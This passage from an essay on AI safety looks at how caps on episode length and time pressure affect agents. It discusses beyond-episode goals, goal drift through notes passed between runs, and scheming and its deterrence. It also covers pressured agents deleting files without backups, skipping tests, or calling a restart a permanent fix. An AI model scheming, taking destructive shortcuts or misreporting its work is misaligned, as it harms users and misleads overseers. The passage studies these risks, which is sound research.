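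Lifting the cap in deployment changes what an agent can do without changing what it values. An agent with a stopping reflex would leave the extra room unused. An agent that had hurried because it believed it was short of room could work for longer once it learned otherwise. If it also had a beyond-episode goal, it could carry out plans too long for a training episode. Tests under the old cap would not show how an agent behaves at turn 120, so developers should test agents at the length they intend to allow.

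A cap on each piece of reasoning may also not limit the system as a whole. *Reasoning Cache* uses repeated summaries to let a model continue to about ten times its training length. Such summaries could also affect the model's goals. The 2026 blog post warns that notes passed between runs might gradually change a model's goal from one that concerns a single episode to one that concerns many, because the two motives are so similar and the change does not reduce reward.

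Developers may also raise caps during training to teach longer tasks. Carlsmith distinguishes training on longer episodes from using short episodes to teach a model to pursue long-term results, and thinks both affect the chance that the model develops a goal extending beyond the episode. A short cap therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will have only short-term goals.

Haste can cause harm whatever the agent's goals are. An agent rushing to submit may delete files without a backup, skip the tests, or describe a restart as a permanent fix. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that approaching deadlines and tight budgets can lead even well-meaning agents to put finishing the task ahead of safety rules. Those pressures come from the task itself. A deadline learned in training might have the same effect when the task has no deadline, though nobody appears to have tested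 this.

Working faster is sometimes right. According to *Late but Valuable* (2026), models tested on the Gaia2 benchmark did worse on time-sensitive scenarios at a higher effort setting than at a lower one. Developers therefore want agents that respond to real deadlines and ignore ones that no longer apply. Stating the actual limit would help an agent that is mistaken about its budget, but an agent that stops by reflex would probably need further training under varied caps.

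Carlsmith suggests that developers might use time pressure to discourage scheming, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term plans and about whether it is being tested. A tight cap would leave less room for that reasoning, but it would also leave an honest agent less room to check its own work.
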